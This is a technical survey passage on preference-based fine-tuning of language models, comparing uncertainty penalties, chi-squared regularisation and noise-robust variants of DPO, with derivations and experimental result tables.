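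Reversing the signs in Hahami and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1, it gives response B a reward of 4.78, above its mean of 4. An optimistic policy would produce B more often, so annotators would soon compare it with other responses. If the fifth model's score for B was accurate, the new labels would lower the other models' scores for B.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses optimism in an iterative training algorithm. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the previous policy writes another, and an annotator picks the better one. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the labels so far, adds a bonus for the remaining uncertainty, and calculates the best policy for the increased reward.

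Calculating such a bonus for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so some methods try to encourage exploration without an explicit uncertainty estimate. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that an existing form of exploration bonus can fail to favour uncertain responses when the objective includes a KL penalty. It proposes giving a larger bonus to responses that the sampling policy rarely produces, although rarity is only a rough substitute for reward uncertainty.

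A bonus may be unnecessary if the KL penalty is strong. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analysed a greedy method that samples from the optimal policy for the current reward estimate and adds no bonus. They measured regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best policy on the KL-regularised objective over T rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound on the greedy method's regret is proportional to

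$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T$$

while the bound for an optimistic method is proportional to d/β, with the same remaining factors. The quantity d, called the eluder dimension, measures how often a new response can still be surprising to a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. It can be very large for flexible models. The greedy method has the better bound when e^(2/β) log T is smaller than d.

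The exponential comes from how much two policies can differ. If each is optimal for some reward between 0 and 1, their probabilities for any response differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β). At β = 1, this factor is 7.4, so the current policy produces every response at least about one-seventh as often as the best policy would, and the randomness inherited from the reference policy provides enough exploration. At β = 0.1, the factor is 485 million, and the current policy might almost never produce the best response. Over 5,000 rounds, the greedy method has the better bound if d exceeds roughly 63 at β = 1, or about 4 billion at β = 0.1.

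Wang and colleagues prove the same kind of greedy bound for preference labels, where the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. They also ran a small simulation with numerical rewards, three prompts and three possible responses. The greedy method had much lower regret when the KL penalty was strong or moderate, and the optimistic method had lower regret when it was weak. Upper bounds and a tiny simulation don't establish how weak the penalty must be for the optimistic method to do better with a language model. Reward-model scores also often span several points. If they span 5 points, β = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.02 in the theory, which is well within the range where a bonus has the better guarantee.

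A developer can use both optimism and pessimism in the same project, by adding a bonus for uncertainty while annotators are still labelling responses and then a penalty for it when training the final policy on the finished data. Collecting labels during training can also expose errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. If every reward model gives some style of response too high a score with little uncertainty, the policy will produce more of it, and annotators will have many chances to mark it down, provided they recognise that the responses are bad.

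## How does an uncertainty penalty enter DPO, which has no separate reward model?

DPO has no reward model score from which to subtract an uncertainty penalty. A developer can instead include the penalty in the objective from which the DPO loss is derived, which shifts the margin in the loss. This requires an uncertainty estimate u for each response in the preference pairs, usually from an ensemble of reward models.

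### From a penalised reward to a shifted margin

With the uncertainty subtracted from the reward, the KL-regularised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy that maximises it is proportional to π_ref exp((r − u)/β). Solving for r, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_u(x) + u(x,y)$$

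The annotators' choices depend on r and not on the penalised reward, so the whole right-hand side goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The normalising term cancels as before, but the two uncertainties can differ, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + u(x,y_c) - u(x,y_r)\big)$$

Xiong and colleagues derived this loss (their printed formula lacks the leading minus sign), and Houliston and colleagues later derived the same loss. The penalty changes the weight on each pair's update from σ(−m) to σ(−m − u_c + u_r). The table shows this weight at the start of training (m = 0) and the margin that would fit the data if 90% of annotators preferred the chosen response.

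| Uncertainty of chosen | Uncertainty of rejected | Weight at the start | Margin that fits a 90% preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

If the chosen response is the uncertain one, the policy moves towards it slowly. If the rejected response is the uncertain one, the policy moves away from it faster than in DPO. This is pessimistic, but it makes a wrong label more harmful. The last column assumes many labels per pair. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the shift slows the policy but doesn't give it a stopping point.

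Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for the penalised objective when the reward is a linear function of known features. The learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the average penalty on the comparison policy's responses. It therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The proof requires u to bound the reward model's error, and they call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem.

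The guarantee also relies on a penalty that covers every possible response. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to any response the policy produces. The DPO loss uses u only for the two responses in each pair, so a response that appears in no pair incurs no penalty, however uncertain its reward. This is a serious weakness because DPO can shift probability onto these responses.

### When both responses are equally uncertain

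The shift is zero when the two uncertainties are equal, even if both are large. Suppose a prompt about an obscure tax rule has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. A and B give detailed advice and have rewards of 2 and 1, each with an uncertainty of 2. C recommends an accountant and has a reward of 1 with no uncertainty. At β = 1, the ordinary optimal policy gives C a probability of 21%, and the penalised policy gives it 67%.

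Under both policies, A is 2.7 times as likely as B. If the data compare only A with B, the shifted loss is therefore identical to DPO's, and the policy never learns to favour C. Pairs that include C would restore the penalty's effect, because the uncertainties of the two responses differ by 2.

If the uncertainty depends only on the prompt, the shift is zero for every pair. Such a penalty has no effect on the optimal policy in reinforcement learning either.

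Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, avoid the cancellation by no longer comparing the two responses directly. Their method, UAPO, learns a score a(x) for each prompt, called the utility anchor. Training pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above the anchor and the rejected one's below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UAPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - a(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(a(x) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

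The anchor now appears in two separate terms and does not cancel. At the start of training, raising it from 0 to 1 would increase the weight on the chosen response from 0.50 to 0.73 and reduce the weight on the rejected one to 0.27.

Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty, with a policy proportional to π_ref exp((r − a)/β). But the anchor a is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Training doesn't tie the anchor to uncertainty either. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the anchor lies halfway between the two implicit rewards, whether or not the label is reliable. A high anchor also strengthens the push towards the chosen response, whereas a pessimistic penalty would weaken it.

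The anchor works better as a learned threshold between good and bad responses. A threshold lets UAPO train on unpaired responses. This is useful for data sets such as UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, usually treated as one winner and three losers. Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data of this kind and report results competitive with pairwise methods. Those results support using unpaired responses more than they support the uncertainty interpretation.

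### Multiplying the reward instead

Houliston and colleagues prevent the cancellation by multiplying the reward by exp(−u/τ), where the temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. After the same derivation, each implicit reward has a factor of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(k_c\,\hat r(x,y_c) - k_r\,\hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad k = e^{u/\tau}$$

If both responses have the same uncertainty, this is the DPO loss with β replaced by kβ. The policy then stays closer to the reference on uncertain pairs, as a penalty should ensure. But two steps in the argument are doubtful.

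The reward is now k(r̂ + β log Z), where Z is the normalising constant. The difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses therefore contains an extra term, (k_c − k_r)β log Z, which vanishes only if the uncertainties are equal. Houliston and colleagues drop this term because, they say, Z is close to 1 in practice, but it need not be. If the penalised rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Z is about 4 at β = 0.6, the value in their experiment, and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1. With k_c = 1.3 and k_r = 1, the missing term would be 0.25 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

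A better defence of the loss is that preference data leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, and one choice of that constant makes Z exactly 1. Minimising the loss amounts to making this choice. But the choice matters under a multiplicative penalty, because halving a reward of 2 lowers it to 1, while halving a reward of −2 raises it to −1. When Z is 1, responses with positive rewards become more likely than under the reference policy, and those with negative rewards become less likely. The penalty therefore pulls uncertain responses back towards their reference probabilities. This is cautious, but it can make an uncertain bad response more likely than it would be without the penalty.

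The other doubtful step concerns the size of the updates. The gradient on a pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\tilde m)\big[k_c\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - k_r\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big], \qquad \tilde m = k_c\hat r(x,y_c) - k_r\hat r(x,y_r)$$

All implicit rewards are 0 at the start of training, so σ(−m̃) is 0.5 for every pair. A response with a factor of 1.3 then gets a 30% larger update than in DPO, although Houliston and colleagues wanted to weaken updates on uncertain pairs. The update becomes smaller than DPO's only after m̃ has grown. If the rejected response's implicit reward stays at 0, this happens once the chosen response's implicit reward passes about 1.1. At β = 0.6, the chosen response is by then more than six times as likely as under the reference policy.

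Houliston and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, which adds the sum u_c + u_r to the margin. The two terms can't cancel, and their sum weakens the update on an uncertain pair from the first step.

### A test in which the ensemble grades its own penalties

Houliston and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They estimated the uncertainties with five smaller GPT-2 reward models, each trained on 90% of the pairs. These models ranked about 67% of test pairs correctly. The same five models then scored the policies' responses to 500 test prompts.

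The table shows mean scores, with each penalty at the strength that did best across all prompts. The last column covers the 50 prompts whose chosen and rejected responses had the highest combined uncertainty.

| Responses | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen responses in the data set | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference of uncertainties added to the margin | 0.021 | −0.292 |
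| Sum of uncertainties added to the margin | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The multiplicative penalty clearly leads on all prompts, where the standard errors are about 0.011. However, DPO improved on the starting model by only 0.025, so a method that simply trained harder might also have beaten it. The best multiplicative penalty gave a response of average uncertainty a factor of 1.3. If every response had that factor, the method would be DPO with β = 0.78. Houliston and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.6 and 1 but not between them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from treating uncertain responses differently.

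The additive version may have been identical to DPO. An appendix gives average uncertainties for chosen and rejected responses that agree to nine decimal places. The team calculated them after converting the scores in each pair into probabilities that apparently add up to 1. Two such probabilities always vary by the same amount across an ensemble, so if training used these values, u_c − u_r was zero for every pair.

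The larger problem is that the ensemble used as the grader scored the answers people had chosen below the starting model's on the 50 most uncertain prompts. One test prompt asks which herbs can cure cancer. The data set's chosen answer warns against using herbs for this, and the ensemble gave it 0.65. A model trained with a weak additive penalty listed supposed remedies that included raisins, an antidepressant and "Lampshade", and the ensemble gave that answer 3.1.

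The reported spread in the scores was about the same for both answers, 0.25 for the warning and 0.27 for the list. The reward models therefore made the same mistake, and subtracting their disagreement would have barely changed the ranking. The multiplicative models also wrote favourably about herbs, and their answers scored between 2.1 and 2.5. An independent judge might have ranked the methods quite differently.

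### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A developer can also make DPO pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this by penalising large departures from the reference policy more heavily. They measure departures by the average probability ratio

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

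which is 1 for the reference policy itself. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is only 2.8, but C is about 250.

C limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the reward difference between two responses from the reference policy. If one of the two comes from π instead, the average error is at most √C × ε, or about 16ε in the example. Penalising C therefore penalises the worst error that the data allow.

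The method, χPO, penalises the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the DPO derivation requires. Writing ρ for the ratio π_θ/π_ref, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(\rho_c) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_r)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

where the clip limits the difference to twice the largest possible reward in either direction. DPO has log ρ in place of φ(ρ), so the change takes one line of code. The effect on the optimal policy is large, because the probability ratio now grows roughly in proportion to r/β and no longer exponentially.

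In the earlier example of a blind spot, one response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a score of 8, while every other response scores 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives this response a probability of 75% with the KL penalty and 0.7% with the combined penalty. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are almost 100% and 7.7%. However, the combined penalty equally limits an excellent response with the same score and reference probability.

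Huang and colleagues give an example that shows why KL regularisation alone is not enough. The reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 50%, two rare responses 0.05% each, and a poor response the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one rare response, and 0 for the other rare response and the poor one. In a data set of 1,000 pairs, neither rare response appears 14% of the time. When neither appears, a reward function that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses fits the data as well as the true one. If training settles on the swapped rewards, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response a probability of 96%. χPO gives it 0.5% and the safe response 99%.

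For any comparison policy π′ and a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that the policy π̂ learned from n pairs satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. J is expected true reward, R the largest possible reward, V a bound on the differences between implicit rewards, and |Π| the number of policies that the model can represent. The sign ≲ leaves out a constant. What matters is that the bound depends on C(π′) alone, so χPO competes with any policy that the reference policy covers well. DPO's corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

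The bound shows how the error scales, but it isn't a usable estimate of the error, since e^{2R} is already about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β also depends on C(π′), which a developer doesn't know. A β chosen without it gives a weaker bound that scales with C(π′) instead of its square root. The result also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if preferences can take any form, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

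In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

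The difference between χPO and DPO was not significant at DPO's usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05. A poor choice of β or too much training does far less damage to χPO than to DPO, although four passes at β = 0.05 still hurt it. The same β also gives a heavier total penalty in χPO, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

The theory assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the preference pairs. A high ratio ρ reliably means that the data contain few similar responses only if this assumption holds. Developers often use pairs generated by other models, and the Reddit comparisons in this experiment are older than Pythia. A response can then be rare under the reference policy but common in the data, and χPO will needlessly limit how much the policy raises that response's probability.

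*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does without this assumption. The method trains several policies with DPO on different parts of the data and treats their implicit rewards as an ensemble. Implicit rewards from different policies can differ by a constant for each prompt, so the method centres each one on its average over responses that the policy did not train on. It then gives every response the lowest of its centred rewards. The final policy is the best KL-regularised policy for these pessimistic rewards, and finding it takes no reinforcement learning. The DPO policies provide the uncertainty estimate, but the method would miss an error that they all share, as any ensemble would.

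### A supervised term as an adversary

Many developers add a supervised loss to DPO, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this addition can be a form of pessimism. They begin with a contest between the policy and an adversary that picks the reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

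Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, and L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the preference pairs. The adversary chooses r to lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline's, but L_pref penalises any r that fits the labels badly. The adversary therefore has little freedom to change the rewards of responses that the data cover well, and much more freedom with the others.

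To turn this contest into a practical loss, Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy achieves a reward, minus its KL cost, of β log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward and substituting DPO's formula for r cancels β log Z and leaves −β log(π/π_ref), averaged over the baseline's responses. Since π_ref is fixed, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big]$$

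With the chosen responses as the baseline, the second term is the usual supervised loss, which removes an ambiguity in DPO. In the earlier example with two contradictory labels, DPO's loss was the same whether the policy gave the two labelled responses 50% each or 1% each. The supervised loss, before weighting, is 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, so even a small η favours keeping probability on the labelled responses. But the term raises the probability of every chosen response, including those that annotators chose by mistake, so it doesn't protect against label noise.

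For the original contest, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a comparison policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The data must cover the comparison policy and the baseline, but the responses need not come from the reference policy. Their measure of coverage can also be less strict than C. A response that appears in no pair can count as covered if the rewards of similar responses largely determine its reward.

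The guarantee holds for the practical loss only if the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. To ensure this, Liu and colleagues assume that for any two reward functions in the class, a third does at least as well for the adversary as their average. Linear reward functions meet this condition, but neural networks in general do not.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised term can fail without the condition, as their four-response example shows. The true and swapped rewards fit the data equally well, and by symmetry they have the same supervised loss when the reference policy is the baseline, so adding that term doesn't favour either one. The average of the two reward functions would give both rare responses 0.5. The policy would then gain nothing by moving away from the safe response, and the supervised term would select it. But the model in the example can't represent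 that average. The example proves that the general guarantee fails, but it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in training, because a large language model can represent far more than two reward functions.

Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. GPT-4 preferred responses from models trained with this loss to those from DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with 150 comparisons each, neither result is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. These are small gains at ordinary settings. Longer training or a much lower β, as in the χPO experiment, would have better tested whether the loss protects against overoptimisation.

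### What each method needs

| Method | Extra input | Guarantee | Condition most likely to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty difference in the margin | Uncertainty of each response in the pairs | Competes with policies whose responses have low uncertainty | The penalty must also cover responses outside the pairs |
| Multiplicative penalty | Uncertainty of each response in the pairs | None | Not applicable |
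| χPO | None | Competes with policies that the reference policy covers well | The pairs must come from the reference policy |
| DPO with a supervised term | Baseline responses, such as the chosen ones | Competes with policies that the data cover well | The class of reward functions must be close to convex |

χPO and the supervised term are much cheaper, and they discourage the policy from moving onto responses outside the data, which a shifted margin does not. But χPO, like a plain KL penalty, treats a good response and a blind spot alike if they have the same score and reference probability, so a separate uncertainty estimate can still help.

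A developer could combine χPO with an uncertainty penalty. Subtracting u from the reward in χPO's objective and repeating the derivation adds u_c − u_r to the difference inside the clip. The chi-squared term would then restrain the policy on responses outside the preference pairs, while the uncertainty difference would adjust the updates on responses in the pairs. None of these papers tests the combination.

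## How should doubt about a label change what a preference pair teaches?

Uncertainty about the responses is little help when the label is wrong. An annotator can compare two ordinary answers, of a kind the reward model scores accurately, and still pick the worse one. A developer who suspects this can give the pair less weight, cap the margin it can produce, or train on the reversed label. The best choice depends on whether the label is wrong or only looks wrong.

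### How one wrong label outweighs four right ones

DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the policy favours the response labelled as better. This weight is close to 1 when the policy's ranking strongly contradicts the label. For example, five similar pairs might have one wrong label, even though every careful reader would prefer the same kind of response in all five. Once the policy favours the better responses by a margin of 2, each correct label has a weight of 0.12 and the wrong one has a weight of 0.88. The wrong label then outweighs the four correct ones combined (0.48), so the margin shrinks. The two sides balance at a margin of 1.39, where each correct label has a weight of 0.2 and the wrong one has a weight of 0.8.

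That balance holds only if the policy treats the five pairs alike. A large model can instead memorise the mislabelled pair from its wording and learn the wrong ranking for it, which becomes easier with each pass through the data. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the preferred ones in the data set. On the original labels, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. When the team flipped 20% of the labels, the win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

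### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and the developer knows ε. The DPO loss on a pair with margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the reversed pair is ℓ(−m).

*Conservative DPO*, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two losses in proportion to the chance that each label is right:

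$$\ell_{\mathrm{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Differentiating gives an update weight of (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m), which simplifies to σ(−m) − ε. The weight reaches zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Past that point the weight is negative and training pulls the margin back. A memorised pair can therefore do only limited damage, because its own loss stops pushing at 1.39.

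Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their *robust DPO* uses

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction looks odd, but it makes the average come out right. Let m be the margin under the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the annotator gives that label, and with probability ε the annotator gives the opposite one, which swaps m and −m in the formula. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel in the average, leaving

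$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

Robust DPO's expected loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. Its update weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), where m is the margin and ε is the probability that a label is flipped. At ε = 0.2 this weight never falls below 0.33, so training on a single pair increases its margin without limit. If that pair's label is wrong, robust DPO moves the model in the wrong direction more strongly than DPO does. It relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh this error.

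| Margin | DPO weight | Conservative, ε = 0.2 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Robust DPO corrects the average bias that flipped labels cause, while conservative DPO guards against memorising individual pairs. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer one kind of response, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. If 20% of the labels are flipped, that kind of response wins only 74% of comparisons. Given plenty of similar pairs, DPO learns a margin of 1.05 and robust DPO learns the correct 2.20. Conservative DPO learns 0.59, which makes the average bias worse, because its smoothing pulls the preference further towards 50% after the noise has already done so.

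If labels are flipped with probability ε, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match the accuracy of DPO with clean labels, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and the correct labels, and they then flipped each label with 40% probability. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.83 for conservative DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. Conservative DPO did worst because it smooths labels that are already noisy. With 40% of labels flipped, the better review wins 60% of comparisons, and smoothing by the same rate lowers this to 52%, which leaves almost no preference to learn. Robust DPO restores the 60% to 100%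 and lets the margin grow freely, which suits a task where a more positive review always scores higher.

The same corrections apply to the loss of a separate reward model. In the film-review task, PPO reached 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a conservative one and 0.94 with a robust one.

This was close to an ideal test for robust DPO, since the flips were random and the team knew their rate. The error rate of real annotators is unknown, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. If the observed share of wins is p′ and the developer assumes a flip rate of e, robust DPO's target preference probability is (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). For the 74% in the example, assuming 10% gives a cautious target of 80%, while assuming 30% gives 110%, which no margin can reach, so the margin keeps growing.

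A single noise rate also poorly describes noise that depends on the content of the responses, one of the problems *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) addresses. If annotators err rarely on easy pairs and often on hard ones, robust DPO with one average rate overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones.

### Using the policy's ranking as evidence

The flip model already provides a way to doubt some labels more than others. It gives the observed label probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the negative logarithm of this can itself be used as a loss. Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because its average on noisy labels is not the clean DPO loss. With plenty of pairs, however, it still has the correct minimum, which is also 2.20 in the example. It avoids large updates on labels that contradict the policy's ranking. At a margin of −4 and ε = 0.2, its update weight is 0.05,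 compared with 0.98 for DPO, because a label that contradicts such a firm ranking is probably a flip. The danger is that the policy's ranking may be wrong, in which case training ignores a correct label.

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, also reduces the weight on strongly contradictory labels, and it needs no estimate of ε. It adds a bounded term to the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

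With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the update weight is 0.31 at a margin of −4, about 1 at a margin of 0, and 0.07 at a margin of 4. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy has not yet ranked firmly either way.

The bounded term tolerates noise because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. This makes its average over many labels for similar pairs linear in σ(m), so the minimum is at the end favoured by the majority of labels. Random flips do not change which end that is as long as the flip rate is below one half.

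ROPO alternates this training with filtering, which removes the 20% of pairs with the largest loss. For each discarded pair, it generates new responses to the same prompt, forms candidate pairs in which an original response is labelled better than a new one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

On the Reddit task, flipped pairs made up about 60% of the fifth of pairs with the largest loss under ROPO, and about 34% under DPO. Both losses fall as the margin rises, so for any given policy they would rank the pairs the same way. The improvement must therefore come from the policy that ROPO trains, which is consistent with that policy memorising fewer wrong labels.

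The table gives win rates for Mistral-7B. GPT-4 judged the outputs of models trained on UltraFeedback against those of an older OpenAI model, and the outputs of models trained on Reddit posts (TL;DR) against the preferred summaries.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
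| Conservative DPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Robust DPO's performance fell less than DPO's as the noise grew, but it started lower and was ahead only at 40% noise. Conservative DPO did not help on either data set. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching ε to the real noise rate, which includes any errors already in the data sets.

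The ROPO paper's own breakdown on UltraFeedback suggests that its new loss helps more than filtering, although the paper describes filtering as the most effective part of the method. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering added 1.7 points, and the newly generated pairs lowered it by 0.4. With no labels deliberately flipped, the loss and filter together scored 89.4%, slightly below DPO, and ROPO matched DPO only once the new pairs were included. Its lead over DPO on clean data is therefore weak evidence that it handles noise well.

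Other methods limit extreme pairs in different ways. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which optimises against worst-case pairs and has a coefficient, β′, that controls how much training relies on the data. According to *PORT* (2026), Winsorized DPO limits the influence of outlier pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) introduces a method that uses the margin to regulate training.

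### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

A probably flipped pair still contains information, since its reversed label is probably right. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use this by giving each pair three weights, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. The method first standardises the margin, subtracting a running average μ and dividing by a running standard deviation s:

$$z = \frac{m-\mu}{s}$$

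It then sets the weights in proportion to

$$q_{\mathrm{clean}} \propto a_{\mathrm{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{flip}} \propto a_{\mathrm{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{tie}} \propto a_{\mathrm{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

where the constants a are starting weights and the temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the evidence counts. The corrected loss is

$$q_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\mathrm{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\mathrm{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

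The tie term is smallest when the margin is zero. Without the tie term, the loss would be conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for each pair, except that the rate can exceed one half, which reverses the label.

The policy's early rankings are poor evidence, so training warms up with plain DPO before the corrected loss gradually takes over. The corrected loss counts for more on pairs where one of the three weights clearly dominates. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the warm-up and this gate cut the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. Removing the option to reverse labels cut it to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it by only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came from reversing labels. A version that reduced the weight on uncertain pairs without correcting them reached 53.4%.

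For tests with controlled noise, Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two public data sets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. The table gives the win rate against a DPO model trained on the same labels, averaged over three benchmarks, so 50 means equal to DPO.

| Method | Nectar, no added flips | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, no added flips | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
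| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

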